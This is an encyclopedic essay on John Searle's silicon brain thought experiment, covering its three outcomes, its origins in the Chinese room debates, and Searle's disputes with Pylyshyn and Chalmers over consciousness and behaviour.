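# Searle's Silicon Brain Thought Experiment and Its Three Outcomes

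## The ideas behind the scenario and where it came from

The silicon brain is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about what would happen to a person's consciousness if silicon chips gradually took over the work of the brain. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle asks the reader to imagine slowly going blind because their brain is deteriorating. Doctors implant chips in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, and vision returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until silicon has replaced the whole brain. Searle considers three possible outcomes: the mind carries on unchanged, consciousness vanishes while behaviour stays normal, or consciousness remains while behaviour vanishes. Searle was an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also wrote on language and society. He died on 17 September 2025,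 aged ninety-three, according to Robert Lawrence Kuhn's *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025) and First Things' *The Common Sense of John Searle*.

### Consciousness and the theories Searle opposed

Searle uses "consciousness" in an ordinary sense, to mean the inner, felt states that a person has when awake or dreaming but not in dreamless sleep. In an article for neuroscientists, Searle (1998) describes conscious states as "subjective, sentient, aware experiences". A headache is one, and so is the look of a red object. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. He argues that if intelligence is judged by outward performance, then thermostats and pocket calculators have some, and the word loses its psychological interest. He also writes a good deal about intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a thought or sentence is about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. He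 thinks consciousness and intentionality are connected, because in his view an unconscious belief counts as a belief only if it is accessible to consciousness.

Searle introduced the silicon brain to challenge the idea that the mind has "some important internal connection to behavior". The logical behaviourists held this idea in its purest form. For them, being in pain is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, such as wincing, groaning, or saying "yes" when a doctor asks whether it hurts. The stock objection, which Searle goes over in the book, involves an imaginary superactor, who performs agony perfectly but feels nothing, and an imaginary superspartan, who is in agony but never shows it. Anyone who finds both cases coherent already has the main ideas behind the silicon brain, in which surgery separates feeling from behaviour in a single patient.

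Type identity theorists hold that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. On this view, pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres ("C-fibres" in the stock example), much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Lightning and the discharge are the same event, rather than two events that occur together or one that causes the other. People had a name for that event long before they knew what it was.

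Functionalists thought this tied the mind too closely to one kind of material. On their view, a state is pain because of its causal role: injury causes it, and it causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists care about inner states and how they affect one another, but not about what those states are made of. Searle, who regarded functionalism as the orthodoxy of his day and thought it plainly false, often objected that it implied a contraption of stones or beer cans would have beliefs if its parts stood in the right causal relations. Functionalism is also incompatible with the identity theory. Ned Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that if pain is a functional state, it cannot be a brain state, because creatures without brains could have the same functional organization as creatures with them.

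Searle's own position, biological naturalism, holds that brain processes cause conscious states and that those states are themselves features of the brain. On this account, pain is a biological phenomenon that neurons produce, as the stomach and gut produce digestion. To explain how something can be both an effect of the brain and a feature of it, Searle usually compares consciousness to liquidity. The behaviour of water molecules explains why the water in a glass is liquid, yet the liquidity is a condition of the whole body of water, not a second substance. Consciousness is supposed to be a higher-level feature of the brain in the same way.

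The silicon brain thought experiment depends on the difference between saying that neurons cause pain and saying that pain is the firing of neurons. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then a head without C-fibres contains no pain of that kind, whatever the chips do. If neurons cause pain, silicon might cause it too, since different causes can have the same effect, just as a gas flame and an electric element can both boil a kettle. Whether silicon can do what neurons do then depends on its causal powers, meaning what it can bring about, and above all on whether it can bring about consciousness. A functionalist would expect the patient's mind to survive as long as the chips preserve the right causal roles, and a behaviourist would need to know only that the patient still acts normally. Searle rules out less in advance than any of these views, which is partly why he can entertain all three outcomes.

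Critics have often suspected that biological naturalism is unstable. Searle insists that consciousness is real, subjective and irreducible, which sounds like property dualism, the view that the world contains mental properties over and above the physical ones. He also insists that consciousness is an ordinary part of the physical world, which sounds like materialism. Searle replies that both labels are obsolete and that "physical" never had to mean "not mental". Whether or not that reply succeeds, the thought experiment relies only on his claim that brain processes cause consciousness.

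### Two kinds of possibility

When Searle calls an outcome possible, he may mean either of two things, and the later dispute with his critics turns on which.

Something is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction. It is logically possible for a stone to drift up to the ceiling when you let go of it, but not for a bachelor to be married, because a bachelor is by definition unmarried. Something is empirically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. The drifting stone is not empirically possible, since ordinary stones near the ground fall when nothing holds them up. Whatever is empirically possible is also logically possible, but not the other way round. Questions about logical possibility can be settled *a priori*, by thinking carefully about what the words mean, while questions about empirical possibility require finding out how the world works.

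Within a page, Searle says that a mind preserved in silicon is a logical possibility and then that he thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. These claims are consistent because something can be logically possible even if it never happens in the real world, as with a stone drifting upwards.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers, who later became Searle's most persistent opponent on this subject, emphasizes the same distinction between what is coherent and what is possible. He remarks that people can make sense of a world without relativity, but this does not show that Einstein was wrong. Similarly, a story about a creature organized exactly like a person but with no experience may be coherent, but its coherence does not settle whether such a creature could exist.

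How strongly the scenario counts against functionalism therefore depends on what the functionalist has claimed. Some functionalists hold that the word "pain" simply means a state with a certain causal role, or that the felt quality of pain is identical with a functional property. These claims allow no possible exceptions, and Chalmers grants that a single logically possible one would refute them, given certain assumptions about how what we can conceive bears on what is possible. Others claim only that in the actual world, as a matter of natural law, the right organization is always accompanied by experience. A merely imaginable exception doesn't refute this weaker claim. An objection to it must give a reason to think that the laws of nature permit the exception.

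### Pylyshyn's chips and Searle's answer

Chip-by-chip replacement first came up in Searle's debates as a way to ridicule his position. In 1980 he published "Minds, Brains, and Programs" in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Its central example is a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the characters (described at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). Searle concluded from this example that running a program is not enough for understanding. He said a machine would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. The journal printed twenty-seven commentaries with the article, followed by his replies.

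One of the commentators, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, examined the implications of Searle's position in *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980). On Searle's view, two functionally identical systems can still differ in their causal powers. Having the same causal powers must therefore be a stricter condition than having the same function, and the difference can only lie in the material. It would follow that a system not made of protoplasm, or something very like it, is most unlikely to mean anything by its words. Pylyshyn then asked his readers to imagine more and more of their brain cells being replaced by integrated circuit chips, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, they would in all likelihood go on talking exactly as before, but at some stage they would stop meaning anything by it. What other people took for words would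 be, for the speaker, "just certain noises that circuits caused you to make".

Pylyshyn thought this astonishing and expected his readers to agree. He did not argue that it was impossible, so a reader who finds nothing absurd in the picture has no reason yet to give up Searle's view. But Pylyshyn also objected to Searle's comparison of intentionality with lactation. Searle had argued that since nobody is surprised that only some kinds of biological system can produce milk, nobody should be surprised if only some can produce meaning. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance defined by its chemical composition, and asked whether Searle was proposing that the brain secretes intentionality and that one might test for it by titrating brain tissue.

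He then asked which "stuff" was supposed to matter: assemblies of cells, single neurons, protoplasm, protein molecules, atoms of carbon and hydrogen, or elementary particles. "Let Searle name the level", he wrote, and one could simulate it perfectly well in the wrong kind of stuff. He added that the man in Searle's own example is made of the right stuff and still doesn't understand Chinese. The demand for a level was serious, but this last point is weaker than it looks, because Searle had never said that being made of brain tissue is enough for understanding any particular language.

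Searle began his answer by denying that he had ever offered an *a priori* proof that a system of chips could not have intentionality. He wrote that this was an empirical question and that he had said so repeatedly. He argued that a system would have to duplicate the relevant causal powers of the brain, and that running a program does not guarantee that it does. He thought it evident that water pipes and toilet paper lack those powers, and he classed this too as an empirical claim. For example, he said it would have to be tested whether someone repairing a damaged brain could reproduce the electrochemical basis of intentionality in some other substance, "say silicon". He complained that his opponents had made such a test pointless, since on their view any substance will do if it runs the right program.

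The damaged brain and the silicon repair both appear there, twelve years before the book. Searle already doubted that silicon would work, but he did not claim to have ruled it out, and he thought the way to find out was to look. He kept this view, and in a later letter to The New York Review of Books he again denied holding that "only systems made of neurons can be conscious".

Searle's answer is a fair correction of Pylyshyn, at least if one sets aside the words "in all likelihood", which had already stopped short of attributing a proof to him. But it is a thin response to the demand that he specify a level. Elsewhere in the same set of replies, Searle admits that he does not know how the brain produces mental phenomena and adds that apparently nobody else does. His position had hardly changed by 1998, when he allowed that neurons and synapses might be the wrong units but insisted that some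 elements of brain anatomy must be the right ones. It is respectable to hold such a view without knowing the mechanism, since people knew that willow bark eased pain long before anyone could identify the molecule responsible. But it leaves "causal powers equal to the brain's" without much content of its own. Pylyshyn's complaint still applied, because Searle had not explained what a difference in causal powers amounts to, beyond the inability to have intentionality.

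A second disagreement underlies the first. Pylyshyn spoke of *simulating* the chosen level, but for Searle a simulation of a process need not have the effects of that process. Even if they accepted the same chip, Pylyshyn would say that a chip with the right inputs and outputs has everything about the neuron that matters to the mind, while Searle would ask whether it had reproduced the causes of thought or only their pattern.

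### The demon, the further versions and the "old chestnut"

In 1980 the philosopher John Haugeland, another of the commentators, imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A demon stimulates each neuron as though its neighbours had fired normally. Haugeland argued that she would still understand Chinese, although her neurons had lost the causal powers that Searle thought essential. Searle agreed that she would understand but denied that her neurons had lost anything; they merely needed some help. He wrote more generally that if the stand-in operates at a low enough level to reproduce the causes and not merely describe them, it will also reproduce the effects. So on Searle's own view some replacements would leave the mind intact, and his dispute is over which ones.

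The demon reappeared two years later in Steven Savitt's "Searle's demon and the brain simulator", part of the journal's second round of commentaries on Searle's article. The brain simulator is a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's head. Chalmers lists Savitt, Pylyshyn and Tom Cuda among the forerunners of his own argument from gradual replacement. Cuda's 1985 paper, "Against Neural Chauvinism", used the idea of replacing neurons step by step to argue against the view that there is something special about neurons as such. Pylyshyn had used the idea to tell readers what he thought Searle must expect to happen. Cuda, and later Chalmers, put it to the opposite use, taking the gradualness of the change as a reason to think that experience would survive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places a 1984 discussion by David Cole and Robert Foelber in the same line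 of descent.

In the book, Searle calls the thought experiment "something of an old chestnut". He says that he does not know who first used it, and supposes that anyone who thinks about these topics will come up with something similar sooner or later. He had been using it in lectures for years. He also says that he had used it in print, and cites a 1982 text. His only work from that year in the book's bibliography is *The Chinese room revisited* (Searle 1982), a four-page reply to the second round of commentaries. Both its reference list and Savitt's include Haugeland's commentary. The published precursor Searle had in mind therefore most likely belongs to the argument over the demon, in which something other than a neuron does a neuron's work. The book's bibliography omits Pylyshyn's commentary, although Searle had answered it in print.

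In Searle's 1992 version, the patient risks losing consciousness altogether, beginning with sight, whereas Pylyshyn's subject loses the meaning of words. Pylyshyn allowed for one result and meant it as an embarrassment. Searle includes an altered version of it as the second of three outcomes and treats it as a possibility worth exploring. Pylyshyn mostly describes the scene from outside, with observers hearing what they take to be speech, though his phrase about noises "for you" hints that someone inside is still listening. Searle tells the reader to take the patient's point of view throughout and ask, "What would it be like for me?"

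## The three outcomes and how possible Searle took each to be

Searle tells the story in the second person. The doctors treating your failing sight try silicon chips as a last resort. The chips work, and the doctors are as amazed as you are. By the time they have replaced your whole brain, your skull contains only silicon, which you can hear rattling when you shake your head.

Searle doesn't say how a chip connects to a living neuron, how many neurons one chip replaces, or whether the chips run a program. He calls the outcomes variations on a story, and in each variation he stipulates again what the chips can do.

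### What happens to the patient

In the first outcome, you go on having the same sorts of thoughts, experiences and memories as before. Searle explains that mental states normally come between the senses and the body's movements. A red object causes an experience of red, and that experience causes you to say "red". In this outcome, the chips reproduce the whole chain, including the experience.

In the second outcome, the chips preserve the link between input and behaviour but not your conscious experience. As the silicon spreads, your conscious experience shrinks, but nobody watching you notices any difference. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going totally blind, but you hear your own voice, "completely out of your control", reporting a red object in front of you. Searle then imagines your experience shrinking to nothing while your behaviour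 stays the same.

This passage can seem contradictory, because Searle writes that the shrinking has no effect on your behaviour and, in the next sentence, that you are losing control of it. Both can be true. An observer sees no effect because your body does what it would have done if you were well, but you no longer control it.

In the third outcome, your mental life continues unchanged, but you become less and less able to act on your thoughts and intentions, until you are totally paralysed. You hear the doctors say that the chips are maintaining your heartbeat and breathing but that you are "obviously brain dead", so they might as well unplug the system. You want to shout that you are still conscious and can perceive everything around you. Searle remarks that he didn't really need the chips for this case, because cutting a person's motor nerves would have the same result, and some patients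 with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, are in much the same condition.

| Outcome | The patient | What observers see | What the chips copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: mind and behaviour both preserved | Notices no change | A normal person | The brain's power to cause both consciousness and behaviour |
| Second, aware stage | Knows that sight is going, and hears their own voice report normal sight | A normal person | The input-output function, without the lost experience |
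| Second, final stage | Has no mental life | A normal person | The input-output function of the whole nervous system |
| Third: behaviour lost, mind preserved | Thinks, feels and perceives, but cannot move | Someone who seems brain dead | The power to cause consciousness, and vital functions such as heartbeat |

The opening scene doesn't fit all three outcomes equally well. In the second outcome, either the first chips restored your sight and you later lose it again, or they restored only your reports of seeing, in which case the doctors were wrong about their early success and you were the only person who knew. Searle doesn't choose between these readings.

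Someone who thinks silicon could never cause consciousness can still accept the start of the thought experiment, where a few chips pass signals to healthy tissue. These chips are a prosthesis, like a cochlear implant, and the remaining brain can still do whatever brains do to produce experience. The difficulty begins when chips replace the tissue that consciousness depends on.

### The aware stage and the final stage

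The loss of consciousness in the second outcome has two stages, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. In the aware stage, you are losing your sight, but much of the rest of your mind still works well. You hear the doctors and understand their question. You know that you can't see and want to tell them, but to your astonishment your mouth says something else. In the final stage you are, in Searle's words, "mentally dead", and no longer experience anything.

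In a 1997 online reply to Searle, Chalmers describes the aware stage as Searle's position. The patient might notice the change but be unable to express it, and might feel paralysed inside a body they cannot control. This description cannot apply to the final stage, since a patient with no consciousness cannot feel trapped.

Searle's instruction to take the patient's point of view matters most for the second outcome. To observers "you are just fine", but from the inside you are gradually dying. The first outcome would look exactly the same to observers, so you can tell the two apart only by imagining the patient's experience.

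Taking the patient's point of view works well while the patient is still aware, but less well for the final stage. You can imagine losing your sight, and then perhaps your hearing and the thread of your thoughts, but you can't imagine from the inside having no experience at all, because there is nothing it would be like. You have to extrapolate from the shrinking of experience, or describe the patient from the outside, as a body that talks without consciousness.

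I don't think this is a serious objection to the final stage. People can understand that they were unconscious during an operation, even though they can't imagine it from within. But the most vivid part of Searle's story, the voice reporting a red object, illustrates only the stage where the patient is still aware. A reader might find that stage easy to picture and still doubt that a body could keep doing everything a person does without a mind. Another reader might accept the mindless body but wonder how the trapped patient's thoughts could continue without affecting anything the patient says.

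### Logical possibility, and what the argument needs

Searle calls the first outcome, in which the mind survives, a logical possibility that nobody can exclude on *a priori* grounds alone. He says the second, in which the mind disappears while behaviour stays normal, is "also not to be excluded" on such grounds. He does not say how possible he considers the third outcome, paralysis, but he must think it at least logically possible, since he mentions real patients in a similar condition.

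Searle's main purpose requires only that the outcomes be logically possible. He wants to refute the view that there is "some sort of conceptual or logical connection" between conscious states and outward behaviour. If there were such a connection, nobody could coherently describe a case in which one occurred without the other. One coherent description is therefore enough to refute the view, even if the case could never happen. Searle uses the patient who behaves normally without a mind to argue that behaviour is not sufficient for consciousness, and the paralysed patient to argue that it is not necessary. The patient whose mind survives serves as the normal case for comparison.

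What would actually happen if surgeons tried this is a separate question, and Searle is firmer about some outcomes than others. He doesn't think it "even remotely empirically possible" that the mind would survive, because he finds it absurd to expect silicon alone to have all the causal powers of neurons. But he offers this as an empirical claim, which nobody could establish *a priori*.

If Searle is right about silicon, the paralysis case is also doubtful, at least as he tells it. The patient's mind survives the replacement of the whole brain, so the chips must be causing it. People with living brains, however, certainly are sometimes paralysed and conscious. Searle doesn't draw this consequence, but his remark that he could have done without the chips suggests that it wouldn't have troubled him.

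Searle gives no such verdict on the second outcome, in which consciousness disappears but behaviour stays normal. He explains how it might happen by referring to the brain regions on which consciousness seems to depend, which suggests that he means more than that the outcome involves no contradiction. Later in the chapter he imagines engineers trying to build an unconscious robot with all the behavioural abilities of a conscious one, and he calls this "a well-defined research project". Since he has just dismissed the first outcome as absurd, a reader could easily conclude that he expects the second.

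Searle claimed less for the example when he returned to it five years later in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*. He describes only the version in which chips reproduce a person's behaviour without the consciousness, and leaves out the trapped patient and the other two outcomes. The resulting machine utters sounds such as "I find this line of poetry thrilling" but has no more feeling than a tape recorder. He concludes that such a system is logically possible because there is "nothing self-contradictory about the supposition".

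### Whether silicon could be conscious

The word "absurd" is hard to reconcile with what Searle wrote shortly before and after the book. He began his January 1990 Scientific American article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, by asking whether a machine could think. He answered that of course some machines can, because humans are biological machines and they think. He added that it "might be possible to produce a thinking machine out of different materials altogether", such as silicon chips or vacuum tubes. This might turn out to be impossible, he wrote, "but we certainly do not know that yet". He called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs".

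He was just as permissive in 1997. In his review of Chalmers, Searle wrote, "You might build an artificial brain using some other medium", and again mentioned silicon chips and vacuum tubes. Two months later, he and Chalmers exchanged letters about the review in *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997). Searle wrote that in principle "we might build a conscious machine out of nonbiological materials", and asked why an artificial brain shouldn't cause consciousness if an artificial heart can pump blood.

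Each time, Searle attaches the condition that anything other than a brain that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. In the 1990 article, he derives this from the premise that brains cause minds, and compares it to saying that an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. In the book, his example is aeroplanes, which don't need feathers but do need the power to overcome gravity, as birds do. The condition therefore doesn't require any particular material.

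Searle's principle that anything that causes consciousness must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's doesn't help anyone decide whether silicon would work. Searle called it a trivial consequence of the fact that brains cause consciousness, and Chalmers agreed in their 1997 exchange that it was "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful". The comparison with engines makes the principle sound more informative than it is, because an engineer can measure an engine's power on a test bench before anyone puts it in a car, while nobody has a comparable way to measure a brain's power to cause consciousness.

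When Searle writes that "for all we know" a silicon machine might think, he is talking about the actual world and how little anyone has found out about it. He is also talking about the actual world when he calls the duplication of neurons in silicon empirically absurd. The difference between logical and empirical possibility therefore doesn't reconcile "absurd" with "up for grabs."

It helps to separate how confident Searle was from what he claimed to know. Someone can find a possibility absurd and still admit that they can't rule it out. In the book's next chapter, Searle expresses his doubts about other materials in much milder terms. He writes that until there is an adequate theory of how brains produce consciousness, we have to keep "an open mind about its possible chemical bases". For all anyone knows, he says, there may be no theoretical obstacle to consciousness in systems made of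 other elements. His "hunch" is that consciousness will prove at least as chemically restricted as digestion, which comes in different varieties, although not just anything can digest anything. Nothing he knew in chapter 3 seems to justify a stronger word than "hunch".

The first outcome also requires more than conscious silicon. The chips have to continue a particular person's memories, thoughts and experiences without interruption, and produce the right behaviour. In the 1997 review, Searle requires only that an artificial brain have enough causal power to cross the "threshold" of consciousness. A silicon device might cross that threshold and still fail to continue the patient's mental life. One could therefore think the first outcome impossible in practice while leaving open whether silicon could be conscious.

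So Searle is not necessarily contradicting himself, but this reading fits his words awkwardly. He never says he is distinguishing a continued mind from a merely conscious machine, and his remark about duplicating the causal powers of neurons is general. He also admitted that science was very far from an adequate theory of how the brain produces consciousness. That gave him grounds for doubting that silicon would work, but hardly for calling the idea absurd, so his word "hunch" better describes what he was entitled to believe.

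Searle was more consistently dismissive of ordinary machines. In the 1990 article, he notes that his computers give off heat and hum, and asks whether there is any logically compelling reason why they could not also give off consciousness. He answers that there is none, but that scientifically "the idea is out of the question". He takes the same view of thermostats in his review of Chalmers. These verdicts don't settle the silicon brain case, because the surgeons in the story can use any silicon device with the powers the story requires, not just ordinary computer chips.

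### Why the second outcome looks like a prediction

Readers can arrive at a prediction by combining Searle's story with his doubts about silicon:

1. Surgeons replace the patient's whole brain with silicon chips.
2. The patient's behaviour stays normal throughout.
3. Silicon chips cannot cause consciousness.

If all three are true, and if consciousness has no source besides the brain or whatever replaces it, then the patient ends up behaving normally without being conscious, which is the final stage of the second outcome. The first premise comes from the story, and the third seems to come from Searle's remark about empirical absurdity. Anyone who also attributes the second premise to him will think he is committed to the conclusion.

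Searle assumes for the sake of the example that the patient's behaviour would stay normal, but he never asserts that real chips would have this result. In the book he calls the normal behaviour "our stipulation", and when he explains how the case might arise he writes that "we further suppose" that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. In the 1997 review, he similarly asks the reader to suppose that someone could construct an unconscious system that behaved as if it were conscious.

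Searle's other views give him a reason to be cautious here. He thinks that consciousness normally helps to control behaviour, and in the 1997 review he writes that "you can't write a book if you are unconscious". If so, losing consciousness should normally disrupt what a person does. The patient would go on behaving normally only if the chips replaced everything that consciousness used to do. Perhaps they could, but nothing in Searle's view guarantees it.

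Searle leaves out a fourth possibility, that the patient might lose both consciousness and normal behaviour as the chips replace the neurons, and then die. He never says that his list is complete, and this outcome wouldn't help his argument because it doesn't separate the mind from behaviour. Still, if silicon is as poor a substitute for neurons as he believed, a failed operation seems at least as likely as a patient who behaves normally but has no mind.

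Searle readily granted that machines could imitate some human behaviour. In the 1990 article, he sees no difficulty in programming a computer to print "I love you, Suzy", and in his Chinese room argument he supposes a program whose answers nobody could distinguish from a native speaker's. He probably found it easier to believe that silicon could preserve behaviour than that it could preserve consciousness. But printing a sentence is much easier than doing everything a human nervous system does, and he could suppose a perfect imitation for the sake of argument without expecting surgeons to achieve one.

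The three premises together imply only that consciousness has gone by the end, not that it would fade gradually. Chalmers points out that if the fully silicon system has no experience, experience may have faded during the replacement or vanished suddenly at some point. The premises also don't imply a stage at which the patient is aware of going blind, since the patient might lose their sight and the ability to know they had lost it at the same moment.

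The mistaken reading appears in Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018), which discusses a version of the experiment in which electronic neurons gradually replace biological ones. Özkural reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected no change in conscious experience, and that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued along similar lines. He then writes that Searle "maintains that the experience would gradually vanish", citing *The Rediscovery of the Mind*.

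Özkural describes the second outcome correctly but presents a possibility as a prediction. Searle maintained that experience *could* gradually vanish while behaviour stayed the same, and he doubted that silicon would preserve the patient's mind. Neither claim implies that a patient who received the chips would still behave normally while their experience faded. The mistake is understandable because the passage contrasts Searle with people who did make predictions.

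Chalmers agrees with Searle that the second outcome is logically possible, meaning that experience could fade while a system's functional organization stayed the same, but he denies that the laws of nature permit it. In the 1997 review, Searle replies that nothing in Chalmers's argument shows such a mismatch to be impossible, and he gives the example of a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but lacks anything like the brain structure needed to cause consciousness. He claims that, as far as anyone has shown, the laws of nature allow a system to behave like a conscious person without being conscious, though he does not predict that this would happen. To make that claim persuasive, he needs to say something about how brains produce consciousness and how they produce behaviour.

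## Why Searle held that consciousness could vanish while behaviour continues

Searle's case for the second outcome rests on a claim about what brains do. They cause conscious states, and they also cause the body to move. Searle treats these as two separate abilities, so a system might have one and lack the other. He sets out the argument as three propositions that nobody can consistently hold together:

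1. Brains cause conscious mental phenomena.
2. There is some conceptual or logical connection between conscious mental phenomena and outward behaviour.
3. The brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement, so a system could have either without the other.

According to Searle, most of the philosophers he criticizes accept the first two claims. He offers the silicon brain as a reason to accept the third. Since he also takes the first to be a plain fact about nature, he concludes that the second is false. He calls this result "the principle of the independence of consciousness and behavior".

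The second and third propositions contradict each other even without the first, but the first gives a reason to believe the third. If the brain produces consciousness, then consciousness is one of several things it produces, and an organ can lose one function while keeping another. A pancreas that no longer makes insulin can still make digestive juices. On this view, it is plausible that a brain, or its replacement, might keep moving the body after it has stopped producing experience.

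But Searle's opponents accept the first proposition only on a loose reading. A behaviourist can agree that the brain causes pain, meaning that the brain disposes people to wince and groan. On that reading, pain isn't a separate product, and the comparison with the pancreas fails. Searle means that the brain causes a felt state, which then causes the wincing. In 1997 Searle wrote that a functionalist has to deny that brain processes cause pains, because on that theory the processes are the pains. So the first proposition supports the third only in a sense that his opponents reject.

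The second proposition is vague. The mindless patient and the paralysed patient are counterexamples to the claims that certain behaviour guarantees consciousness and that consciousness guarantees certain behaviour, but they don't rule out looser connections. Someone might hold that pain is by definition the state that usually makes people wince, or that nobody could have learned the word "pain" if people in pain had never shown it. Both views allow for an occasional patient whose behaviour doesn't match their experience.

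Searle also states his conclusion more strongly than his examples justify. He writes that "behavior, functional role, and causal relations are irrelevant" to the existence of conscious states. The silicon brain example is relevant only to behaviour. To show that functional role is irrelevant too, he would need a patient who lost consciousness while the causes and effects inside the head stayed the same, but he says only that the chips copy the input-output functions of the whole nervous system.

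The principle is about what consciousness is. Searle still thinks that people learn about one another's minds partly from behaviour, and that consciousness normally controls behaviour. This last belief is the hardest to reconcile with the second outcome.

### Failing brain regions and unhappy robots

Searle uses anatomy to explain how behaviour could outlast consciousness. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, consciousness depends on particular regions of the brain, "such as, perhaps, the reticular formation", a network of cells in the brainstem that helps keep people awake. He asks the reader to suppose that these regions decay until they produce no consciousness, while the chips take over the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system.

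The death of the tissue responsible for consciousness explains how the patient might lose it, but not how the patient's behaviour survives, because behaviour depends on the same tissue. Severe damage to the reticular formation, for example, can put a person in a coma. For behaviour to continue, the chips would have to send the rest of the nervous system the signals the dead region used to send, without producing any experience. Searle simply supposes that they can. He is entitled to do so in a thought experiment about what is conceivable, but he gives no new reason to believe that the region's two functions can be separated to someone who doubts it.

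The example of the reticular formation also fits Searle's story awkwardly. Its failure would presumably dull all of a patient's experience, as drowsiness does. Searle's patient goes blind but stays alert enough to be amazed by it, which suggests damage to the visual system instead. This mismatch matters little, since Searle's "perhaps" leaves the choice of region open.

Searle's second thought experiment involves no surgery. Engineers are designing robots for a production line, but the robots are crude and do the finer work badly. The engineers know enough about the electrochemistry of human consciousness to build robots with a low level of it, and these can make distinctions that the unconscious robots could not. The engineers can also establish scientifically that the conscious robots are miserable, so they try to build replacements with exactly the same abilities, using hardware that they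 know will not cause consciousness. Searle supposes that they succeed and can retire the unhappy robots.

The robot example illustrates the point more simply than the silicon brain. The reader compares two machines that do the same work, only one of which feels anything, and doesn't have to imagine their own mind disappearing or what a half-converted brain would be like.

In the story, conscious robots can do things that unconscious robots could not, and then an unconscious robot does them all. This is not a contradiction if "could not" refers only to the unconscious robots the factory had at the time. Consciousness would then be one way of making fine distinctions, and the engineers would have found another. Searle needs to say the same about the patient, whose chips do what experience used to do.

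A functionalist could accept the whole story as long as the replacement robots work differently inside. If the engineers had copied the conscious robots' inner organization part for part, a functionalist would deny that they could know the new hardware was unconscious. Searle assumes that they know this, so the robots give a functionalist no reason to think that material matters.

### How much imagination can settle

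Both stories depend on the reader finding them coherent. Searle appeals to his "intuitions" in calling the conscious robots perfectly coherent, and he expects the reader to agree.

*Zapping the zombies* argues against the idea of what philosophers call a zombie, a being that seems just like a person but has no experience. It notes that Wittgenstein, Ryle and Dennett all gave arguments that would imply zombies are inconceivable. Many philosophers think those arguments put too much weight on behaviour and too little on what happens inside the organism, and *Zapping the zombies* offers an argument meant to avoid that objection. People can be wrong about what they have imagined. Someone might think they had pictured a finite list of all the prime numbers when they had only pictured a very long list. If people who think they can imagine Searle's second outcome are making a similar mistake, his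 argument loses its main support.

Searle gives his own reason for caution in the next chapter. Nagel had argued that people can always conceive of any neural activity without pain, so present-day concepts can't explain why it has to hurt. Searle replies that this may only reflect ignorance, just as somebody in the Middle Ages might not have seen why water had to be liquid when its molecules moved in a certain way. He thinks that if people fully understood the brain, they would probably find it obvious that a brain in a certain state had to be conscious. They already react like this in everyday cases, since nobody who sees a man screaming with his foot caught in a punch press can seriously conceive that he feels no pain.

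Searle's reply to Nagel is sensible, but it also applies to Searle's own stories. If ignorance explains why people can imagine neural activity without pain, it might also explain why they can imagine a patient who talks normally and feels nothing. A functionalist could predict that a full understanding of the brain will make it obvious that anything organized like a brain must be conscious.

Searle could answer that his principle is about concepts, and that no discovery about the brain can make a coherent story contradictory. This protects the principle only by limiting it to logical possibility. Imagining the patient would then show nothing about what silicon chips would actually do.

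Searle also has better evidence for consciousness without behaviour than for behaviour without consciousness, the two halves of his third proposition. Some paralysed patients are conscious but cannot show it, so the first does occur. His support for the second comes from the two stories and some epileptic patients, whom he discusses for a different purpose.

### Why Searle rejected the molecular duplicate

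Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* describes a more extreme case than Searle's, in which a being is identical to a normal person down to the last molecule but has no conscious states. Searle says he "would not be willing" to take this step. He thinks such a being is impossible because the structure and function of the brain are causally sufficient for consciousness.

In 1992, Searle wrote that two brains of exactly the same type, down to the last molecule, must have the same mental life, because the same causes have the same effects. A silicon brain is a different cause, so it might have different effects. Searle can therefore allow that a patient with a silicon brain might have no mind, while denying that a molecular duplicate could lack one.

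Chalmers agrees that the actual laws of nature rule out the duplicate. But he argues that a world with different laws could contain one without contradiction, and concludes that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. Searle argues that a system could have all of a person's behaviour without consciousness, so consciousness isn't behaviour. Chalmers's argument looks very similar, with physical structure in place of behaviour. Yet Searle calls it invalid, so he has to explain where it goes wrong.

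Searle first tried an example with flying pigs. He wrote that if we may change the laws of nature, we can imagine a world with the same microstructure as ours in which pigs fly and rocks are alive. Nobody would conclude from this that flying and life are not physical.

In their later exchange of letters (Chalmers and Searle), Chalmers replied that Searle had the argument the wrong way round. To show that flying isn't physical, one would need a world physically identical to ours in which nothing flies, not a world with added flying pigs. He also pointed out that a world with flying pigs has extra matter in the air, so it can't have the same physical structure as ours. Chalmers is right on both counts. The positions of all the particles determine whether a pig is in the air.

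Searle's second attempt is better. He answered that if consciousness is a physical feature of the brain, a world without it differs physically from ours. Chalmers can describe the two worlds as physically identical only by not counting consciousness as a physical feature, which assumes what he set out to prove.

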